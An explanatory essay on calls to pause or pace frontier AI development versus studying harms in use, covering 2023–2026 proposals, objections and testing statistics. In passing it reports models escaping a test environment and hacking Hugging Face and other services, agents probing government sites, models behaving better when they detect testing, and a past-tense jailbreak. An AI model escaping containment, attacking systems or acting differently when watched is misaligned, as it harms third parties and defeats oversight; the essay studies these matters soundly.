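# Can AI Progress Be Slowed for Safety, or Only Studied as It Goes?

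## What is being asked for, and what "unworkable" could mean

Since 2023, some AI developers, researchers and lawmakers have asked for AI development to slow down so that safety methods can catch up. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, was an early call that drew wide attention. By the autumn of 2026, the heads of leading AI companies were making the same request. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all said within days of each other that development needs to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

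Many people think it is hopeless to ask for a slowdown in AI progress. Some of them, along with others who simply do not want a slowdown, would rather have researchers use monitoring, incident reports and experiments to find and measure AI's harms while people keep using it ("study in use"). Others believe a slowdown is possible and necessary. Much of the argument is confused because people use "slow down" for several different requests and "unworkable" for several different complaints.

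### Frontier models, compute and self-improvement

Nearly all the proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and carry out tasks on the web, whereas older systems each did one job. Only a few companies build frontier models. The frontier also moves. OpenAI's GPT-4 defined it in March 2023 but is now far behind.

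Compute is the processing power used to train and run these models, and it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Training has two main stages, both of which use compute. In pretraining, a model learns to predict huge quantities of text, and in reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) describes the total compute used in a training run as a good proxy for how powerful the model will be, which is why many proposals set their limits in compute. Serving customers also takes compute, so a company must divide its supply between selling its current model and building the next one.

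Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing much of the work of building their more capable successors. A better model speeds up the research that produces the next one, and this cycle could become too fast for people to supervise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that this is already starting across the industry and gave it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. His company, Anthropic, has since proposed tracking how much of its research and development AI performs, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

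### A pause, pacing and a ban

A pause is a temporary stop to training or developing models above some level. It can last for a fixed time, like the six months requested in the 2023 letter, or begin when a trigger is met. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, would have developers stop when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

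Pacing limits how fast frontier models improve without stopping their development. Amodei says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to take enough time to align their models (to make them behave as their developers intend) and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a more mechanical version (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). As Kaplan (2026) describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, companies would adopt common limits based partly on a measured score of model ability, and would commit not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. Under this version, pacing can become a pause, because a company that reaches a limit before its safety work is ready must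 stop there until the work is done.

A ban is a prohibition with no set end. Its usual target is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. A ban may still come with conditions for lifting it. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute also hosts, calls for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and strong public support for it. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* combines a ban on superintelligence with a pause on other advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules in place.

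Some people have asked for none of these, at least not yet. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks for the *option* to buy time. The signatories wanted the US government to help develop the tools for slowing down, which they believed the world lacked. Someone could sign it and still think that using those tools today would be a mistake.

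### Slowing development and halting deployment

Development means training and improving models inside a company, whether or not outsiders can use them. Deployment means making a model available to users, who may be the public, paying customers or the company's own staff. News reports of a company "pausing" often leave it unclear which of the two has stopped.

A company can withhold a model and still build the next one. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company published a 244-page account of the model's abilities but announced no plans for a commercial release. By the summer Anthropic had two newer models in use, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It then suspended both for several weeks to comply with US export controls (Fortune, 2026), which was also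 a halt to deployment.

OpenAI did roughly the reverse in August 2026. It disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued. OpenAI also mentioned in a newsletter on the pause that advertising in ChatGPT would reach 31 more European markets the following week. So even "paused training" can refer to a fairly small part of a company's work.

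The distinction matters because different kinds of slowdown could reduce different dangers. One of OpenAI's reasons for pausing was an incident in July, when its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. A rule about releases would not have prevented this, because it happened during testing. Discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs mostly come from systems already in use, which a pause in training would not remove. The Future of Life Institute said that its proposed six-month pause did not extend to products already on the market.

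The distinction between deployment and development is less clear when a company's own staff use a model. Engineers who use a model withheld from the public to write code for its successor are deploying it, in the sense above, and also speeding up development. If recursive self-improvement takes hold, keeping a model from the public may do little to slow the next one.

### From March 2023 to December 2026

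The Future of Life Institute published its open letter on 22 March 2023. EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy* dates the Statement on Superintelligence to October 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. The Hugging Face incident happened in July, and Fortune dates the "Pacing the Frontier" statement to the 28th of that month. OpenAI disclosed its training pause on 18 August. Amodei published his essay on pacing in mid-September, and Altman and Musk voiced support for a slowdown within days. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). OpenAI halted training of its latest models again that week (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Pachocki proposed common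 limits in late November. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). On the same day Amodei set out principles for legislation in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December.

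### Four claims inside "unworkable"

Someone who calls all this unworkable may mean any of the following about calls to slow AI:

1. Governments and companies will not adopt them.
2. Rivals will not keep to them.
3. Nobody can check or enforce them.
4. They would not make AI safer even if everyone kept to them.

A hypothetical case shows that a plan can fail in one of these ways without failing in the others. Two countries, each with one leading AI company, negotiate a one-year pause on training runs above a certain amount of compute. Inspectors will monitor the data centres, violations carry heavy fines, and either country may withdraw with a month's notice. Suppose the inspectors are competent, both companies are willing, and safety researchers have a year of useful experiments planned, but one president refuses to sign. The plan then fails only on adoption. Suppose instead that both countries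 sign, but after two months one lawfully gives notice because it wants the lead. The plan then fails because a rival leaves, even though the inspections worked. In a third case, both countries stay and both companies honour the limit, but the inspectors can't tell a forbidden training run from ordinary service to customers, so nobody can confirm that the companies are complying. In a fourth, everyone signs, stays and passes inspection, but the researchers learn nothing all year because the flaws they need to study appear only in the larger models that the pause forbids.

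In practice, the failures reinforce each other. Weak checks tempt rivals to cheat, and a government that expects cheating has less reason to sign. But evidence for one claim is often not evidence for another. Condon reported that President Donald Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". His refusal matters a great deal to whether a slowdown is adopted, but is irrelevant to whether a slower pace would make AI safer.

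Whether the claim about adoption is true also depends partly on the people who make it. A legislator who votes against a bill because they think it cannot pass is helping to make that true. And such forecasts go out of date quickly. Cappelletti gave the Sanders-Casar bill long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, but by the end of November, Stanton was reporting that Democrats would take over both chambers in January. That changes the bill's odds, though they may still be long because the White House opposes regulation.

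Doubts about whether rivals would slow down are usually framed as a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Each party does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both held back. The events of August look like a small instance. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed some of its training, while Anthropic maintained that its most capable models needed no pause so long as it followed the safeguards in its own risk report. Still, a company's refusal to slow down alone is weak evidence that it would refuse to slow down together with the others, since the purpose of an agreement is to change that calculation.

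Calling checking and enforcement unworkable can mean that they are not workable yet or that they never will be. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, take the milder first view. Singer calls the science of verification (checking that a company or state is keeping a commitment, without having to trust it) "nascent", and considers investment in it critical. Leicht points out that the industry has not even agreed on what to check, which could be the abilities of models, the allocation of compute, or the split of resources between present products and new systems. As Constantin noted, Altman and Brockman left open where the first limit should sit, who would check it and what would happen to a company that broke it. These gaps count against adopting the proposals as they stand, but that does not mean nobody could fill them.

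Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to show the faults that matter now. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he believes that with the models of 2026, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of serious failure if researchers spent it on alignment. Whether or not he is right about either date, his reasoning shows that whether a slowdown would help can depend on when it happens, so an argument that was sound against the 2023 letter may not apply to a later proposal.

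### Studying harms without halting

"Study the harms and don't halt" can likewise rest on two different beliefs. One person holds it because they think slowing is impossible: rivals will race on regardless, so we should watch closely and repair what breaks. Another holds it because they think slowing is undesirable, say because it would delay cures and economic growth or lose the United States its lead over China. If governments adopted a slowdown that rivals kept to and inspectors could verify, the first person should at least consider supporting it, while the second would still reject it. Evidence on the four claims above can therefore change the first person's view considerably, but persuading the second requires an argument about whether slowing does more good than harm.

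Neither belief makes studying AI incompatible with slowing it. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes tests that the company keeps expanding as models grow more capable and people find new uses for them. A company could run such tests however fast it develops models. When the Future of Life Institute called for its pause, it also backed work on present harms such as bias and misinformation, and described the two efforts as "not mutually exclusive". Amodei's case for pacing depends on study, since he values the extra time because researchers could use it to learn from current models. OpenAI did some of both in August 2026. It kept its largest training run on hold and used smaller runs and tests to examine how its models behave, while customers went on using the models already on sale.

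## The case that calls to slow AI cannot work

People who think nobody can slow AI tend to give several reasons at once. There are five main ones, and they are easier to judge with their premises spelled out:

1. Inevitability. People eventually build any technology that is valuable and possible to build. Advanced AI is both, so someone will build it whatever others sign.
2. Competition. A developer that slows falls behind those that don't, and at least one serious rival (usually China) will not slow. So slowing gives away the lead and leaves the danger in place.
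3. Leakage. A limit works only if it covers everyone who could build a dangerous model. Research spreads, training gets cheaper, and companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. So more and more people escape any limit.
4. Money. Companies and investors have spent so much on AI that they need continued progress to earn it back. The people who would have to agree to a slowdown would lose the most from it, so they will refuse.
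5. Harm. Slowing AI delays its benefits, and rules strict enough to slow it weigh more on small companies than on large ones. So a slowdown would do more harm than good.

Unlike the others, the argument from harm would still apply if slowing AI turned out to be easy. Few people hold all five, and some of the arguments undercut each other.

### Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng since 2023

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, were among the most prominent opponents of the Future of Life Institute's letter. In April 2023 they held an online talk on why a six-month pause was a bad idea. Ng had already written on Twitter that there was no realistic way to stop every team from scaling up language models unless governments stepped in, which he said would be "awful innovation policy." LeCun objected almost entirely because he thought a pause would do harm.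 He likened delaying research to obscurantism and saw no point in regulating research and development, though he was happy for governments to regulate products that reach the public.

So their case did not depend on AI being unstoppable, but it did depend partly on their view that the models of 2023 were nowhere near human intelligence. Amodei agrees that a pause made little sense then, but this reason for opposing one is much weaker now that OpenAI's models have broken out of a test environment and hacked other companies.

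Both men have since questioned the motives of people who ask for rules. Ng told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. LeCun made a similar accusation in November 2025, when Senator Chris Murphy called for regulation after Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its models. He told Murphy that people who wanted to capture the regulators were manipulating him. Ng and LeCun have interests of their own, since Ng runs a fund that builds AI start-ups and LeCun was about to leave Meta to found an AI start-up.

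### Johnson, Sacks and the race with China

The main argument in Washington in September 2026 was competition. The day after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, House Speaker Mike Johnson said on television that Congress should not impose "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). He argued that "China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). President Trump put it more bluntly: "whoever wins AI, wins" (TechRadar, *Pacing The Frontier*).

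Yet Johnson did not object to the companies slowing down by themselves. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he told reporters on 15 September (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). He also said that Congress knew less about the technology than its developers did, and that the developers could not agree on guardrails.

David Sacks had made much the same argument on 12 September. Sacks was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the two companies they could avoid building superintelligence simply by agreeing not to. He wanted them to stop asking for an antitrust waiver or a government approval process, and to accept product liability (the duty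 to pay for harm that a product causes) as the check on their conduct.

This position fits badly with the argument from competition. If American companies lose their lead by slowing for six months, they lose it whether Congress orders the delay or the chief executives choose it. Johnson and Sacks could reply that a voluntary slowdown is easier to abandon if China catches up. That is a reasonable objection to governments controlling the pace, but it leaves open the possibility that a slower pace might be fine. Johnson and Sacks's advice is also difficult to follow in practice, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law. That is why Amodei wanted the government to mediate the talks or at least make them possible.

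Many people who want a slowdown accept that whoever slows alone will fall behind. Amodei's company has said that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) acknowledge the "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow unilaterally, but they treat it as a reason to find ways of slowing everyone together. Whether that premise supports giving up on a slowdown or negotiating one depends on whether rivals would keep to a deal. Even Johnson, who rejected a transnational AI agency, expected Trump and President Xi Jinping to "make commitments to one another" when they met.

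House Speaker Mike Johnson also wanted independent auditors and more transparency from developers. On 29 September he attended a White House meeting with Trump and industry leaders, which he said would be remembered as one of the most historic ever held (*Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*, 2026). According to Amodei, a White House accord has since backed something close to his plan for embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access inside AI companies. So the administration has endorsed part of what others would use to slow AI, even though it refuses to slow AI itself.

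### Leakage and money

Leakage makes the lead that Johnson wants to protect look less secure. By one estimate, in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If that is right, a pause that bound only the leading companies could soon let other developers catch up.

But critics of the race metaphor argue in Lawfare that racing ahead often speeds up the competitors it is supposed to leave behind, because developers copy AI knowledge quickly, including by reverse-engineering rival models and by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. If followers depend on copying leaders, a slowdown among the leaders would slow the followers too, at least for a while.

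The arguments from competition and leakage are hard to hold together at full strength, because a lead is less worth protecting when knowledge escapes easily. More moderate versions are consistent if rivals can copy their way to the frontier and then advance past it on their own. In that case a slowdown would gain some time, but less than its length suggests. How much it would gain depends partly on whether inspectors can track chips and training runs, which is a technical question about enforcement.

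Ravi Kumar S, chief executive of Cognizant, argued against pacing in a TIME opinion piece on 28 September, *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (Kumar, 2026). Cognizant is an information technology company with about 350,000 staff, and it makes money by helping clients put AI to use. A month after the piece appeared, he told investors that this work was part of a "multibillion-dollar opportunity" and that the company had over 8,500 AI engagements, according to *Cognizant Q3 Earnings* (Gandharv, 2026). This financial interest doesn't make him wrong, and his support for AI is not unqualified. TIME's *Why Cognizant CEO Ravi Kumar S Wants to Tax AI Use* (2026) presents him as wanting AI to amplify human labour instead of eliminating it.

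On Cognizant's website, Kumar puts investment in AI infrastructure at $5 trillion and writes that "what matters now is conversion speed", meaning how fast businesses turn that capacity into results. This is a good reason to worry about a halt to deployment but a weaker reason to oppose a pause in training, because businesses could spend years learning to use existing models.

The argument from money has a more general weakness, which is that laws can change what is profitable. Companies cannot recover what they have already spent, whether or not they slow down, so the argument has to rest on future profits. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf believes that the path of any new technology "bends toward money" but that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation rewards some uses and punishes others (Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). On this view,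 money explains why companies are unlikely to slow down unless they are forced to.

A little evidence also suggests that investors will tolerate some slowing. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that it was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. We can't predict from one morning's trading after a short delay how investors would react to a long one.

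### From "nobody can stop it" to "nobody can slow it"

People often call superintelligence inevitable without saying when it will arrive. Someone can believe that humanity will eventually build it and still care a great deal whether that happens in 2028 or 2048. "Nobody can stop AI" implies "nobody can slow it" only if nothing people do affects the speed of progress.

The premise that AI progress is inevitable is very hard to defend, because funding, chip supply and regulation all affect how fast companies can work. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026) recounts that Sacks wrote in August that a regulatory agency for AI would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and handicap the United States against China. Someone who fears this already believes that governments can slow AI. His worry is that they would slow it in only one country,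 which is the argument from competition again, and the claim of inevitability adds little to it.

Some people who think AI is unstoppable still want to govern it. *AI: Why We Can't Stop (but Must Steer)*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, favours early governance whether human-level AI arrives soon or late.

A more careful sceptic could say that AI can be slowed, but not by enough to matter. A two-month delay is no use if safety researchers need ten years. This objection is serious, and to assess it we need to know how much slowing each side has in mind.

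In his November 2026 essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which is close to what Johnson says about a moratorium. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he thinks it can be built safely. Yet he also wants to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". The slowdown he wants is modest. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) quotes him as writing in his September essay that "progress will still seem fast". His last two reasons against a pause concern whether it is desirable, and his worry about authoritarian states applies mainly to a pause that leaves them out.

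Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI's development, thinks this is not enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. The argument from competition is weaker against this plan than against an unconditional pause, because the pause would end if China refused to cooperate. The United States would still risk losing some of its lead while it found out whether China would cooperate.

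Predicting that nobody will cooperate can also help cause that outcome. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told TechRadar that slowing "only works if they believe the other guy is going to slow down too". Two companies might each accept a six-month delay if the other did. If enough officials and commentators convince each company that the other will cheat, both carry on, and the pessimists appear to have been right, even though the deal would have held. Sometimes the other company really would cheat, and a company that trusted it would lose ground. But if everyone involved had heard that cooperation was impossible, their failure to cooperate is weaker evidence that it was.

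### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. Sacks accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would shut out start-ups and open models. In September he told the companies to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also questioned the independence of METR, the nonprofit that Amodei named as a suitable embedded evaluator.

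The columnist Erick Erickson set out the charge in The Patriot Post, in a piece that he says Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote almost entirely. He cites as precedent the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, which in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier. His central point is that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. A $5 million audit would be 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company earning $10 billion a year, but 25 per cent for one earning $20 million. Liability, by contrast, grows with what a product does, so it would cost a market leader more. Erickson notes that Amodei's September essay doesn't mention liability. He adds that people who invested in Anthropic also fund groups that campaign for AI safety, and that the company was about to go public.

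The funding links are weak evidence. Donors protecting an investment would have such links, but so would donors who sincerely feared AI and therefore backed both safety campaigns and the company they thought most careful. The point about fixed costs is stronger, though it fits Erickson's example poorly. He thinks Meta is the competitor with the most to lose, but he also reports that it made over $60 billion in profit last year, so it could easily pay for audits. Restrictions on releasing open-weight models would hurt it much more.

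Amodei had already answered the charge of regulatory capture in August, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised him on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. He wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies while helping smaller competitors, and that many of the rules it supports exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget. He gave the example of SB 53, California's AI safety law, which he said exempts companies with revenue under $500 million, according to *冲刺IPO前夕，Anthropic CEO首次公开回应监管质疑* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. He also says he wants to leave room for open-weight models, although he supports testing them once they approach the frontier. Fortune's AI columnist largely took his side, noting that San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them.

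Exemptions answer the charge of regulatory capture for small start-ups. They are less help to a company that grows past the threshold and begins to challenge Anthropic, which is when an incumbent would most want protection. The charge also depends on how much the rules would burden Anthropic itself. A rule that limits how soon a company may use its newest model to build the next one should hold back the leader most, because it has the best model to use. Amodei proposes such a rule, with a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Parekh notes that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. This counts somewhat against the charge, though two weeks is a fairly small sacrifice. Anthropic would give stronger evidence of good faith by accepting strict liability, or by letting someone else choose and pay its evaluators.

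The bills a company promotes in private are also revealing, and a company can serve itself by asking for weak rules as well as strict ones. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices reached the press. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because its ideas on pacing were too new to put into legal language. This did not persuade the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) objected to the bill's terms and called it "a very bad sign" that Anthropic would offer such a text as a starting point.

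If true, the charge would be a good reason to keep Anthropic from writing the rules, but a company can profit from a warning that is also correct. The charge also conflicts with the argument from money, because if the leading companies expect to gain from a slowdown, their investments are no obstacle to one. A critic can avoid the conflict by saying that the companies want to slow everyone except themselves. That claim can be tested by checking whether the limits they propose would apply to their own largest training runs.

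Others doubt that the companies mean to slow down at all. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel titled his reply to Amodei *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026). Karpf thinks that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, we shouldn't trust him to set the pace of a race his company is winning. Sacks also distrusts the companies, but he would still let them decide whether to slow down.

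## The case for studying harms while AI stays in use

People who reject a slowdown usually propose studying AI's harms while it is in use. They often argue that researchers can learn much of what they need to know about an AI system only after people start using it. If they are right, withholding a model also deprives researchers of evidence about its safety. This is an argument against halting deployment, but a much weaker one against pausing training.

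### From testing to withdrawal

The full cycle has six steps:

1. Before release, the developer and outside experts test the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour.
2. The developer releases it in stages, first to a small group and then more widely.
3. The developer monitors how people use it.
4. Users, companies and researchers report incidents in which it causes harm.
5. Researchers run controlled studies to find out whether the model was to blame, and how often the harm occurs.
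6. The developer corrects the fault, restricts the model or withdraws it, and improves its tests for the next one.

Suppose a company builds a chatbot that gives medical advice. Doctors test it with several thousand questions, and the company fixes the errors they find. The company then opens the chatbot to one hospital's patients. Monitoring shows that patients, unlike the doctors, often forget to mention their other medicines. A pharmacist reports that the chatbot recommended a painkiller to someone taking a blood thinner. One report can't show how common the mistake is, or whether patients would have made the same mistake after searching the web. So researchers randomly assign some patients to the chatbot and others to the hospital's telephone line, and compare the results. If the chatbot does worse, the company can make it ask about other medicines, stop it from discussing drugs or shut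 it down.

Developers already do some of this. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with over 100 expert contributors, reports that 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 that tie their safeguards to test results. Some of these documents cover development as well as deployment. Under Meta's framework, the company should not release a model it rates as high risk and should stop developing one it rates as critical. OpenAI's framework also calls for a halt to development at its highest risk level until safeguards are good enough. So a developer that followed the cycle faithfully could end up pausing development.

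The last step is the hardest to rely on. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Even when withdrawal is possible, it disrupts every business that has built on the model. As a model stays in use, researchers gather more evidence about its faults, but acting on that evidence becomes more disruptive.

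### Harms that depend on people

A model can pass its tests and still do harm because real users behave differently from testers. Bengio and colleagues describe a medical study in which models with strong test scores gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. They also cite research on models that developers had adjusted to sound warm. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, yet they scored about as well as other models on standard tests. The second finding is weaker support for studying models in use, since a better test before release might have caught the problem.

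Effects on society are harder to test for. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, point out that AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not materialised. They also mention the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 description of AI through 2026 was remarkably accurate about the technology but, as he has acknowledged, mostly wrong about its social effects. These cases are too few to prove that such effects are unpredictable, but they suggest that laboratory tests are a poor way to find them.

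Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may behave better when they do. Monitoring real use can reveal faults that this conceals, though the faults may already have hurt someone by then.

### Rare harms and the rule of three

Small tests also tend to miss rare harms. Suppose a model does something harmful in a fraction *p* of conversations, and each conversation is independent of the others. The chance that *n* test conversations include no harm at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95 per cent confidence, we set that chance to 5 per cent:

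(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A company that sees no harm in 10,000 test conversations can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion users having one conversation each would have about 300,000 harmful conversations. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but the company can't tell from this test. It would need about three billion test conversations without harm to lower the upper limit to one harmful conversation among those billion users.

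Suppose one conversation in a million is harmful. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of including a harmful one, whereas a billion real conversations would include about 1,000. This is a strong statistical reason to study models in use, but those 1,000 cases would happen to real people. If only one person in a hundred reports the harm, researchers will hear of about ten.

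Developers can increase *n* quite cheaply by having one AI model play the user in millions of simulated conversations. A bigger problem is that the rule assumes test conversations are a fair sample of real ones. Bengio and colleagues note that people have bypassed models' safety training just by rewording harmful requests in the past tense. Ten thousand present-tense conversations without harmful responses are very little evidence of how a model will respond to past-tense requests.

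To find the most severe harms, developers use red teams, groups that deliberately attack a model to find its worst behaviour, rather than relying on random samples. A red team can find a fault that occurs once in a billion ordinary conversations, but it can't tell us how often the fault will occur in practice. Counting cases in use would show this, but nobody should want to use that method to learn how often a model helps people build biological weapons.

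### OpenAI's iterative deployment

OpenAI studies harms while its AI is in use, an approach it calls "iterative deployment". The company used to expect AI to leap suddenly from toy problems to changing the world, so it treated the systems of the day with great caution. It initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and it expects to learn from each one how to make the next one safe. In its words, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Gradual release is also meant to give society time to adapt.

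The argument works only if lessons carry over from one model to the next. OpenAI describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive". If models improve a lot between releases, lessons from one are less useful for the next. A company that believes in learning from each model before building the next therefore has some reason to welcome pacing, which would make the changes between models smaller or give it more time to learn.

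OpenAI also accepts that some future models may be too risky to release widely, even considering their benefits. It might then test them only in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release tools the AI has developed but not the AI itself.

Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history and thought its statement leaned towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, so its early caution looks more like iterative deployment than an alternative the company later rejected.

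Brundage's point about the burden of proof is important because tests often don't settle whether a model is safe. After 10,000 test conversations without a problem, nobody has shown that the model is either safe or dangerous for a billion people. The company then releases the model if critics must prove danger, but waits if it must prove safety itself.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have a more general reason for focusing on how AI is used. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, because businesses and institutions are slow to change how they work. They also think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies.

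Narayanan and Kapoor think benefits and risks arrive "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". Before a new ability affects society, somebody has to build a product, customers have to adopt it, and regulators may have to approve it. Each stage is a chance to prevent harm, so they worry less about how fast abilities improve. They also want AI to spread. In slides on *AI as Normal Technology* for the World Bank, Narayanan advises policymakers to "improve resilience, promote diffusion".

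The Hugging Face incident is awkward for this view because it happened before release. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving a model a route to the internet counts as use, and that stronger isolation would have prevented the break-in. That is fair, but it means dangerous use can begin inside a company, before any customer could notice and report a problem.

Resilience is the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay from May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan contrast it with nonproliferation, the effort to keep most people from getting dangerous abilities. Someone who gets instructions for a biological weapon from a chatbot still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These measures help regardless of which model the attacker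 used, or whether they used one at all.

Kapoor and Narayanan's example from computer security is fuzzing, in which a program bombards software with unusual inputs to see what breaks. For years, such tools have found flaws at a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems, so software became safer. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the internet's early years were rough and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now.

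They think nonproliferation would gain only a few months because of leakage. Making nonproliferation last would require governments to license models and restrict open weights, which they consider a dangerous expansion of state power. They would rather save precautionary restrictions for cases where less restrictive measures won't work.

This is a good argument against relying on restrictions alone, but a less convincing one against using them at all, because a few months may be enough to repair the most important systems. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare. They also concede that slow adoption offers little protection from misuse, since attackers don't have to wait for businesses to adopt AI, and that resilience needs money and cooperation from many parts of government, which the United States has so far mostly failed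 to provide. Both concessions weaken their case. A fair comparison would be between imperfect restrictions and the resilience that governments are likely to pay for.

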